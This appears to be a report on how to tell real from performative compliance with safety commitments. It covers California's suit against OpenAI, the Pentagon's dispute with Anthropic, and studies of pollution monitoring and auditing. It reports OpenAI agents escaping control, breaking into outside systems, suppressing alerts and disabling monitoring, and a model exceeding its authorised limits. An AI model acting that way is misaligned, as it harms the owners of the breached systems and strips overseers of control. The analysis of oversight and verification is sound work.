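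The suit makes two claims, neither under SB 53, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. The state could in principle cite a breach of SB 53 as an unlawful practice under the first claim, but press accounts of the complaint do not mention such a breach.

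Bonta has not explained the choice, but the three disputes suggest a reason. A claim based on the framework would lead to months of argument over phrases such as "in conjunction with". To show that OpenAI misled the public, the state can compare the company's general assurances with what its agents did. Bonta's office is in effect accusing OpenAI of performative compliance. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the office says that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

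The fines the state seeks under these laws matter less than the other remedies. The state wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state also wants an order to make testing and development safe. The fines would be $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted one violation by each of the two named defendants for each of the 80 incidents Bonta cites, the total would be $400,000, less than a single maximum fine under SB 53. A court could count many more violations, for example if it treated each misleading statement separately.

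OpenAI rejects the accusation. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports his list of the company's actions since July, which include publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework to identify misbehaving agents. Similar incidents at other companies are relevant to whether California is treating OpenAI fairly, but they have little bearing on whether OpenAI's own statements were true.

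The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has disclosed. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It also says it has found no other incident as severe as the one in July. The state points to a case in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics.

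Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI, which told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are self-reported incidents, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, and without the details nobody can tell how many were serious. In October OpenAI also reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, which Bonta cites in his complaint. A company interested only in appearances would be unlikely to disclose these things. But Bonta's use of the disclosures shows other developers that what they admit may later appear in a lawsuit, which may give them reason to report less as well as promise less.

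No court has ruled on these allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the case could produce a fuller account through discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. That would give outsiders records that OpenAI did not select, which SB 53 alone has not done. But Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating AI companies across the industry, including Anthropic and OpenAI. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow presents it as a consequence of the July incident, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it began before OpenAI disclosed the incident. Such investigations can take years, and this one has produced no public finding on whether OpenAI keeps its promises.

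### What OpenAI stopped

As with Anthropic, the best evidence that OpenAI complied in substance is that it delayed some of its own work. In August it paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that the company also delayed its largest planned run of such training until 28 August.

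A longer stop may have followed in September. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they worked with outside tools. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

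These decisions count against Bonta's allegation that OpenAI's internal culture always puts growth first. The shelved release is especially strong evidence because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached the public, whereas in February it had resolved doubts about GPT-5.3-Codex in favour of release.

They are weaker evidence that the framework constrains the company, because OpenAI, like Anthropic, had other reasons to pause. By September it faced a state investigation, angry victims and the possibility of further break-ins. A model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product for business customers. To conclude that the framework caused the pause, outsiders would need internal records showing that staff cited a particular threshold and that managers stopped work because of it. The state could request those records in discovery, and they might help OpenAI as much as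 Bonta.

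## Commitments demanded for United States government AI contracts

The federal government writes the commitments that AI companies must accept to win its contracts, whereas California lets companies write their own safety commitments and then requires them to comply. In 2025 the federal government began requiring the language models it buys to be truthful and politically neutral. In 2026 the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

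### The rule on "unbiased" models

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its images. The order directs agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers do not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

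Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing. Under his guidance, an agency must ask a vendor for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which states what customers may and may not do with the model
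- a summary of the model, the system or its data, typically covering training, known risks and test scores
- tutorials or guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, for which a general inbox is enough

An agency may also ask for additional information, such as the model's standing instructions or the results of the vendor's own bias tests. One kind of test uses paired prompts, which make the same political request twice with the sides exchanged. A model fails if it writes a speech for one party's candidate but refuses to write one for the other's. The guidance does not require the agency or anyone else independent of the vendor to run such a test.

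A vendor can therefore meet the minimum request with documents alone. A large developer will usually have most of these documents already, and none of them has to report a test for political bias. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) treats the rule as a set of disclosure duties. Disclosure is part of the order's aim for neutrality, since vendors may disclose a model's ideological judgments instead of removing them. But truth-seeking concerns how the model behaves, and a user guide is not evidence of that.

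Beyond the paperwork, the contract must require the model to comply with both principles. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. However, the vendor first gets a reasonable period to fix the problem, so being caught once has little consequence. Detection also depends largely on users, who see only their own answers. Someone who asks for a speech and gets one cannot tell that the model refused to write one for a colleague with the opposite politics.

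Agencies have begun to apply the rule. In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) told its purchasing staff to include the principles in all new solicitations and orders for language models. But the rule is not binding for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military command. The Pentagon was making a very different demand for those systems.

### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

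The fullest account of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example. But the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

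In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Better models and more testing could resolve only the first objection, because the second was about what the law permits.

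On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The supply chain risk label is for suppliers that might compromise government systems. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

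The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

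These measures went well beyond withholding a reward. In the model at the start of this report, refusing carried no penalty. If the imposing body fines an organisation 50 for refusing, one that would lose 20 by complying will still accept. Anthropic stood to gain at most $200 million from its agreement, but it estimated that the blacklisting would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. It still refused, either because it valued the two limits very highly or because it expected the courts to protect it.

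### How the courts have ruled

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled directly on the second designation, by two votes to one, rather than reviewing Lin's decision.

| | Judge Lin in California, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
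| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier intend harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to hear Anthropic first | Violated due process | Harmless error |
| Result | Designation unlawful, permanent injunction | Designation upheld |

In this comparison, the account of the appeals court's decision draws on two law-firm analyses, Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. The dissenting judge thought the second law also required malicious intent.

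Together, the rulings leave the Pentagon free to exclude Claude from its contracts and to order contractors to remove it from their work on those contracts. Trump's order to other agencies and Hegseth's ban on all dealings with Anthropic remain blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

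The courts can differ on what the two laws require without contradicting each other, but they also disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The ultimatum supports the appeals court's account, since Hegseth tied the designation to a contract term and a deadline. Michael's memo justifying the designation supports Lin's, since it says the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms and rose further when it behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon may have had both motives, but Anthropic's refusal of a contract term does not by itself explain a ban on commercial dealings unrelated to the military.

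The evidence that Anthropic was dangerous is weak. Michael first warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later dropped that claim because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. This left the possibility that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. The appeals court also relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin's order describes a similar problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later resolved the issues the appeals court cited.

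Meanwhile, the government kept working with Anthropic. In April the White House discussed cooperation on the company's new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Whether a supplier may set limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Voters and courts can hold a government to account for how it fights, but they did not choose Anthropic's chief executive. A commander under attack also can't wait for a company to approve an exception, and Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit.

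Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, makes the same case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier that becomes essential to a mission and then reserves control over lawful uses of its product. At the appeals court's hearing in May, two judges raised a related concern, that the military cannot fully predict what an AI model will do. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large language model, though, and the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

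Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. It presented its limits as advice from a manufacturer that knew where its product failed, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. A contractual limit also differs from a veto because the buyer knows about it before signing. Anthropic reportedly suggested telephone calls, which weakens this argument, but the Pentagon had worked under both limits for about two years and praised the results.

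Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

The government's argument justifies buying from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but not ordering a military contractor to stop using Claude for its own unrelated business.

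### OpenAI's deal and the meaning of "lawful"

Within hours of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. In a later leaked memo to his staff, Amodei wrote that the "safety layer" OpenAI and the Pentagon had supposedly agreed on was "safety theater". He was accusing OpenAI of performative compliance, but he was not a neutral judge, because he headed the company that had just lost the business.

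The test of his accusation is whether OpenAI's terms prohibit anything the law allows. These invented clauses show how much the answer depends on the wording.

| Clause | Lawful uses it rules out |
|---|---|
| No unlawful surveillance of Americans | None |
| No autonomous weapons where Pentagon policy requires human control | Only those that current policy already forbids, and the Pentagon can change its policy |
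| No mass surveillance of Americans | Any mass surveillance that the law permits |

Anthropic held out for a limit of the third kind, but the Pentagon's general policy leaves little room for one. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. If OpenAI's contract follows that order, any written limits in it can do little more than repeat the law, unless the Pentagon gave OpenAI an exception it had refused Anthropic. Limits that repeat the law can still have some value, because they give the supplier grounds to claim breach of contract if the Pentagon breaks the law.

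A technical safeguard could restrict more than the contract does, for instance by making the model refuse to compile files on Americans. But the model would then sometimes refuse lawful orders, which the Pentagon and the appeals court held against Claude. A safeguard that never blocked a lawful order would protect only against unlawful use.

### Promises to the buyer and to the public

Anthropic had told the public that it would not allow these two uses, and the Pentagon demanded that it allow them if they were lawful. It could not keep its promise and also meet the demand. Another company might appear to do both by keeping a ban on mass surveillance in its published policy for ordinary customers and signing different terms with the government. The ban would still apply to most customers, but not to the one best able to carry out mass surveillance.

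The rule on unbiased models can create a milder conflict. An agency may ask a vendor to disclose any changes it made to a model to comply with another government's regulations, which could include those of a foreign country or an American state. If a developer adjusts its model to satisfy a state anti-discrimination law, a federal buyer may treat the adjustment as evidence of ideological bias. The guidance calls only for disclosure, but a vendor that expects suspicion has a reason to make as few such changes as it can.

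The appeals court's ruling gives companies more reason to make promises that never inconvenience a buyer. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government may now be able to use the supply chain law against any American company whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Safety limits that only repeat existing law do not create this risk.

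Hegseth dismissed Anthropic's stand as "corporate virtue-signaling", in effect claiming that the limits were for display. Anthropic risked billions of dollars to keep them, which is good evidence that they were not, although standing up to the Pentagon may also have won it admirers and customers. This evidence applies only to these two limits. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic also published the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that dropped its promise to pause.

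Even while the Pentagon accepted the two limits, nobody outside the government could check whether it followed them. Anthropic could not see the military's prompts and could not enforce its terms by technical means. Although it could promise the public that it would never agree to mass surveillance with Claude, it could not promise that none was taking place.

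## Tests that separate display from real change

Outsiders can read the commitments a company, a ministry or a sports federation has made, but they usually know little about its conduct, just as Anthropic knew little about the Pentagon's use of Claude. They have to infer conduct from evidence, and some evidence distinguishes substantive from performative compliance much better than the rest. Some of the best research on the problem concerns currency restrictions and air pollution, where commitments are fairly precise and researchers can measure what happened.

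### Change compared with what would have happened anyway

A good compliance record may mean only that the commitment was easy to meet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less often, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. Both groups make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are pointless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play. She can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also knows how hard the music was.

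Governments also choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating this from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend in the years before, and admit that both estimates are crude. Suppose a country's tariffs average 20 per cent and are falling by one point a year, and it signs a treaty to bring them down to 15 per cent within five years. The treaty requires a five-point cut from the level at signing, but no change from the trend, which would have brought tariffs down to 15 per cent anyway.

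States that accept Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as imports. Beth Simmons found that signatories were up to 27 per cent less likely to impose restrictions than other states, after controlling for measurable differences between them. Von Stein (2005) re-examined her data, which covered up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* Signatories had restrictions in 26 per cent of the yearly observations, compared with 76 per cent for other states. But among states that signed, the share with restrictions had already dropped from 70 to 31 per cent in roughly the four years before signing. The IMF usually urged governments to sign only after they had reduced or removed their restrictions.

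Von Stein's own model also allowed for influences that nobody can measure directly, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. Under that model, the treaty had little power to constrain states. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them once they join. They objected that von Stein's method relied on strong statistical assumptions, and argued that selection explained little of the difference between the two sets of results.

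The date of a change doesn't show whether a commitment caused it. A government that lifts its restrictions to qualify for signing a treaty has changed its conduct because of the treaty, but in the data it looks the same as one that would have lifted them anyway. A deadline makes the two cases easier to tell apart, because it gives organisations a reason to change at a particular time. The rush of AI safety frameworks around the Paris summit is an example, though companies might have published the same frameworks a year or two later without a deadline.

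### Watched and unwatched conduct

If an organisation complies for show, its conduct should get worse when nobody is looking. That is hard to observe, but Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to do it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses monitoring stations to judge whether counties meet national limits on particulate pollution. To save money, many stations take a reading only every sixth day, and the EPA published the dates in advance. Hardly anything else that affects pollution follows a six-day cycle, so if polluters ignored the schedule, the air should on average be equally clean on monitored and unmonitored days.

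Satellite data from 2001 to 2013 showed 1.6 per cent less particulate pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored days around stations that measured only every sixth day. The gap exceeded 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, or around six-day stations after their monitors were retired. These comparisons make it hard to explain the gap as anything other than a deliberate response to the monitoring schedule.

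Local governments may have helped to coordinate the reductions. On monitored days, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10 per cent more likely to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less. They had a motive, because a county that fails the standard faces costly controls on its factories and can lose approval for highway projects if it keeps failing.

The EPA Office of Inspector General did a similar analysis of data for 2014 to 2020 in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). Near stations that measured every third day, pollution was about 9 per cent higher on the days they were not scheduled to measure. The result for stations that measured every sixth day, the kind Zou studied, was inconclusive. Pollution was also about 4 per cent higher when stations that normally ran every day were out of operation. These stations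 have no scheduled days off, so factories could not have timed their emissions to a schedule. Officials may have switched monitors off when they expected bad air, or the equipment may fail more often in conditions such as heat and smoke.

The inspector general found no evidence of malice at any particular station, and at some stations the air was better on unmonitored days. But the differences could affect legal decisions. Of the stations with worse air on unmonitored days, 18 per cent would have gone from meeting the standard to failing it if the calculation had included those days.

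Daily measurement would remove the opportunity to pollute more on unmonitored days, but Zou cites old EPA figures that put its cost at about $41,000 per station each year, compared with $21,000 for a reading every sixth day. Keeping the schedule secret is cheaper, and the EPA agreed to share it only with the monitoring agencies and their laboratories. Rules on missing data can also help. In an interview with Resources, Zou described an EPA programme for power plants that fills large gaps in a plant's record with its highest recent reading, so the plant gains nothing by losing data. Someone reviewing an AI company could likewise count a safety test with missing logs as failed.

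Comparing watched and unwatched days detects only a difference in behavior, so a factory that breaks the limit every day shows no gap. The comparison also requires a record of the unwatched days, such as the videos that women locked out of the stadium in Mashhad made.

### Evidence the organisation does not control

A regulator can also compare what an organisation reports with an independent measurement of the same thing. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories with a high potential for pollution must hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Independent technicians repeated the measurements and found that 29 per cent of ordinary audits had falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit. Many of the false readings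 were just under the limit.

The study also tested a remedy. For about half of its 473 factories, chosen at random, the researchers changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, so that it could not shop for a lenient one.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
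- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Comparing the same firms under each system showed a similar improvement, so it came from the system itself, not from more honest firms joining it. The factories responded by polluting less, and the worst polluters made most of the reductions.

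All four changes were made at once, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, for example, a factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor. And if factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings an auditor business, even when someone occasionally repeats the readings.

Two measurements of a factory's smoke can differ even when both are honest, because emissions vary from week to week. Random selection dealt with this problem in Gujarat, since such variation should affect both groups of factories equally. Few other comparisons have that protection. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann (2021) compared local governments' pollution readings in five Chinese cities with those from American diplomatic monitors. They concluded that some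 local governments had misreported data to the central environment ministry between 2015 and 2017, particularly on days of high pollution. Monitors in different places may record different air, but location alone does not easily explain why the readings diverged most on highly polluted days, when officials had the most reason to misreport.

Independent evidence often exists only by luck. WADA could detect the altered messages in the Moscow laboratory's database because a whistleblower had copied it more than a year before the alterations.

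### Costly actions and cheap statements

A company that doesn't intend to follow a safety framework can publish one almost as easily as a company that does. But a company that complies only for show has much less reason to accept the loss from delaying a profitable product. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how much this difference matters.

In a hypothetical group of 200 AI companies, 100 comply substantively and 100 performatively, so a company picked at random is equally likely to be either kind. If 95 of the substantive companies and 85 of the performative ones publish a framework, 95 of the 180 that publish, or 53 per cent, are substantive. Learning that a company has published a framework therefore barely changes an observer's belief about which kind it is. If 50 substantive companies but only five performative ones would delay a lucrative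 product over a safety concern, 50 of the 55 that would delay, or 91 per cent, are substantive.

| What the observer learns about a company | Substantive companies like this, out of 100 | Performative companies like this, out of 100 | Chance that the company is substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It published a framework | 95 | 85 | 53% |
| It did not publish one | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| It delayed a lucrative product | 50 | 5 | 91% |
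| It delayed the product, but 40 in 100 companies of either kind had a commercial reason to | 70 | 43 | 62% |

With these numbers, a missing framework is stronger evidence than a published one, because almost every company publishes one. Even ten documents, each as informative as the framework, would raise the observer's belief only to 75 per cent. That assumes the documents are independent, which they would not be if the same policy team wrote them all.

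The last row of the table shows how commercial motives weaken the inference. Suppose that 40 companies in each group have a commercial reason to delay, such as a fault that would annoy customers, and that all of them do. Of the remaining 60 in each group, half of the substantive companies and 5 per cent of the performative ones delay over safety, as before. The first group then has 70 delays and the second has 43, so a delay raises belief only to 62 per cent. If the observer learns that the company had a commercial reason, the delay is no evidence, and belief stays at 50 per cent. This doubt applies to OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

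Some commitments harm an organisation only if it breaks them. According to von Stein, Simmons argued that governments accept Article VIII to reassure markets, because breaking it would damage their reputation. Such a promise is good evidence only if people would notice a breach and care about it. A delay, by contrast, costs money immediately, whether or not anyone notices.

Statements about the European Union's AI Act show how little an easily made claim may contain. Since August 2025 the Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that do not. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched for references to the law in more than 4.2 million cards, the pages on which developers describe a model, dataset or application, on Hugging Face,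 the largest platform for sharing AI models. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033 per cent, mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

About 81 per cent of those cards claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it, typically in a sentence or a paragraph. Some developers told users in the EU only that the Act applied to their use of the model. The statements mostly covered who was responsible and rarely described how anyone complied. A card that linked to a summary of the training data, which the Act requires for general-purpose models, would give readers something to check.

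The study does not measure compliance itself, because a developer can meet the Act's requirements without mentioning the Act, and the Act imposes few or no duties on many items on the platform. Users did little to check the claims. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found 15 discussions alleging violations, ten of them started by one person.

### Money and authority

When a company under investigation points to its compliance programme, American prosecutors have to judge whether the programme is only for display. Under Justice Department guidance, they ask whether it is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith, which includes giving it enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. SaferAI's grades for AI companies' frameworks mainly address the first question.

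Spending too little to cover the required work can reveal a problem before anyone inspects that work. In Gujarat, factories under the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in their sample, cost about 40,000. Auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. The regulator could have concluded from these prices alone that many auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

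One test for an AI company is whether the staff who evaluate a model have enough time and computing power to finish before the planned launch. If a full set of evaluations takes three weeks and managers allow five days, the company's framework is not working as written, whatever appears in the final report. Authority is harder to judge from outside. It depends on whether someone who is not responsible for the product's sales can postpone the launch, and whether that person reports directly to the board.

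A large budget shows only that an organisation could comply. A well-funded safety team may spend its time writing documents, and a safety officer with a formal veto may have learned not to use it. However, an officer may also have never stopped a launch because there was no reason to. The most useful records are of disagreements in which safety staff recommended a delay and managers had to decide whether to accept it.

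### What lasts once the reward is safe

An organisation that changed only to win a reward is likely to slip back afterwards. Qatar, for example, kept the main reforms after the World Cup but met workers' representatives less often. The signatories of Article VIII show a hint of this too. According to von Stein, the share of them with restrictions kept falling just after they signed, then rose somewhat about two years later.

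Zou found that after a monitor that ran every sixth day was shut down for good, the days on which it would have run were no longer cleaner than the others. The evidence suggests that polluters had cut back briefly for the monitor rather than moving their pollution to other days.

The result in Gujarat was more encouraging. The researchers measured every factory's emissions about six months after the last audit visit, so the factories could not have cleaned up just for the auditor. Those under the new system still polluted less than the others. However, the regulator had received the final audit reports only a few months earlier and could still act on them, so the factories may still have felt pressure.

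It takes years to observe whether a change persists after the reward for it ends, and some rewards never end. A football federation's reward for qualifying ends with the tournament, but an AI company always has another model to release and another contract to win. A change can also last without conviction. A factory that has bought a filter may keep using it because removing it would be a nuisance, and this still counts as substantive compliance.

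### How an outside review of an AI company could run

A third-party compliance review could combine several of these tests. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a review might work and what a company would have to decide beforehand. It distinguishes a compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company with a weak framework can pass a compliance review easily, so these reviews could strengthen the incentive to promise less that already exists under California's law.

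Suppose a framework says that staff will test every new model, before release, for the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. The reviewer could look for evidence at four levels:

- Organisation charts and board minutes show who is responsible for the test.
- Internal reports and approval emails show whether staff recorded a test of each model, and who approved the result.
- Interviews, message threads and observation of daily work show whether staff ran the whole test or cut it short to meet a launch date.
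- System logs and access to the model let the reviewer confirm the result or repeat the test.

Compliance becomes harder to fake at each level. Anyone can draw an organisation chart, but faking logs that agree with hundreds of messages and a dozen interviews would require many people to cooperate.

Deeper access also requires rarer skills. The four largest accounting firms know how to conduct reviews and protect secrets but know little about the most advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths, so Homewood and colleagues suggest using both. METR is one of the institutions behind the paper, but the case for combining the two kinds of expertise is still reasonable. The paper offers companies three versions of a review.

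| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts, board minutes | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also records of daily work and technical access |
| Standard | The framework's own wording | A short list of specific checks | A full list of specific checks |
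| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Effect of a bad result | No delay | Certain actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Certain actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A performative company could readily commission the minimalist version of the review. It would choose the date, show the reviewer mostly material it would be willing to publish, and then announce that a review had taken place. The public would learn almost nothing about the company's conduct. The comprehensive version is much closer to real verification, although it still depends on what the company hands over.

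Testing compliance also depends heavily on turning vague promises into checks. A framework may require that a model's safety case, the company's structured argument that the model is safe enough, remain accurate after release. A reviewer cannot easily mark that as kept or broken. Homewood and colleagues break it down into yes-or-no questions, such as whether two named employees monitor the safety case and whether the company reviews the threats every quarter. This makes the review more reliable, but it can open a means-ends gap, in which a company could pass every check while its safety case was wrong.

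Employees may not speak freely to a reviewer. They may fear retaliation or believe that nothing will change, and a record that the company knew of a danger could later help prove negligence in court. Private interviews reduce the fear of retaliation but not the legal risk. Companies also worry about leaks, with some reason. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents caused by outside parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Supervised reading rooms and a log of every file the reviewer opens would lower the risk of leaks but would make the review slower and more expensive.

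The reviewer's incentives may be the most serious weakness, because a firm that wants the same client next year has a reason to be lenient. Homewood and colleagues recommend a reviewer with a reputation to lose and no other business with the company. But the Gujarat auditors risked losing their official certification if they lied, and many lied anyway. The experiment there suggests it would be stronger to have someone other than the company assign and pay the reviewer, and a second team repeat a random share of the checks. The White House Accord of 2026 does not require independent assignment and payment or repeat checks.

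Copying the Gujarat system for AI would be difficult because few organisations can test the most advanced models, and some of those already work for the companies they would review. Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in its first year. Repeating a check is easier with AI in one respect, because a saved copy of a model does not change from week to week as a factory's smoke does. A second team could run the same test on the same copy and compare the results, provided it could confirm that the company had released that version.

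OpenAI made three major releases between June and September 2026, so an annual review might find a missed test only after the company had replaced the model. A review before each major release would find the omission sooner, but the reviewer would be working when the company most wanted a quick answer.

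## What makes a commitment change conduct

Such tests can show whether one organisation has changed. To learn why some organisations change and others don't, researchers compare many that made the same promise. The American chemical industry has an unusually long record for this comparison. Its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme, in 1989, and manufacturers inside and outside the association have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987.

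### The promise after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. King and Lenox (2000) explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that large companies concluded they could do little about public fears on their own. Their association, now called the American Chemistry Council, therefore made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The researcher Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe or untrustworthy.

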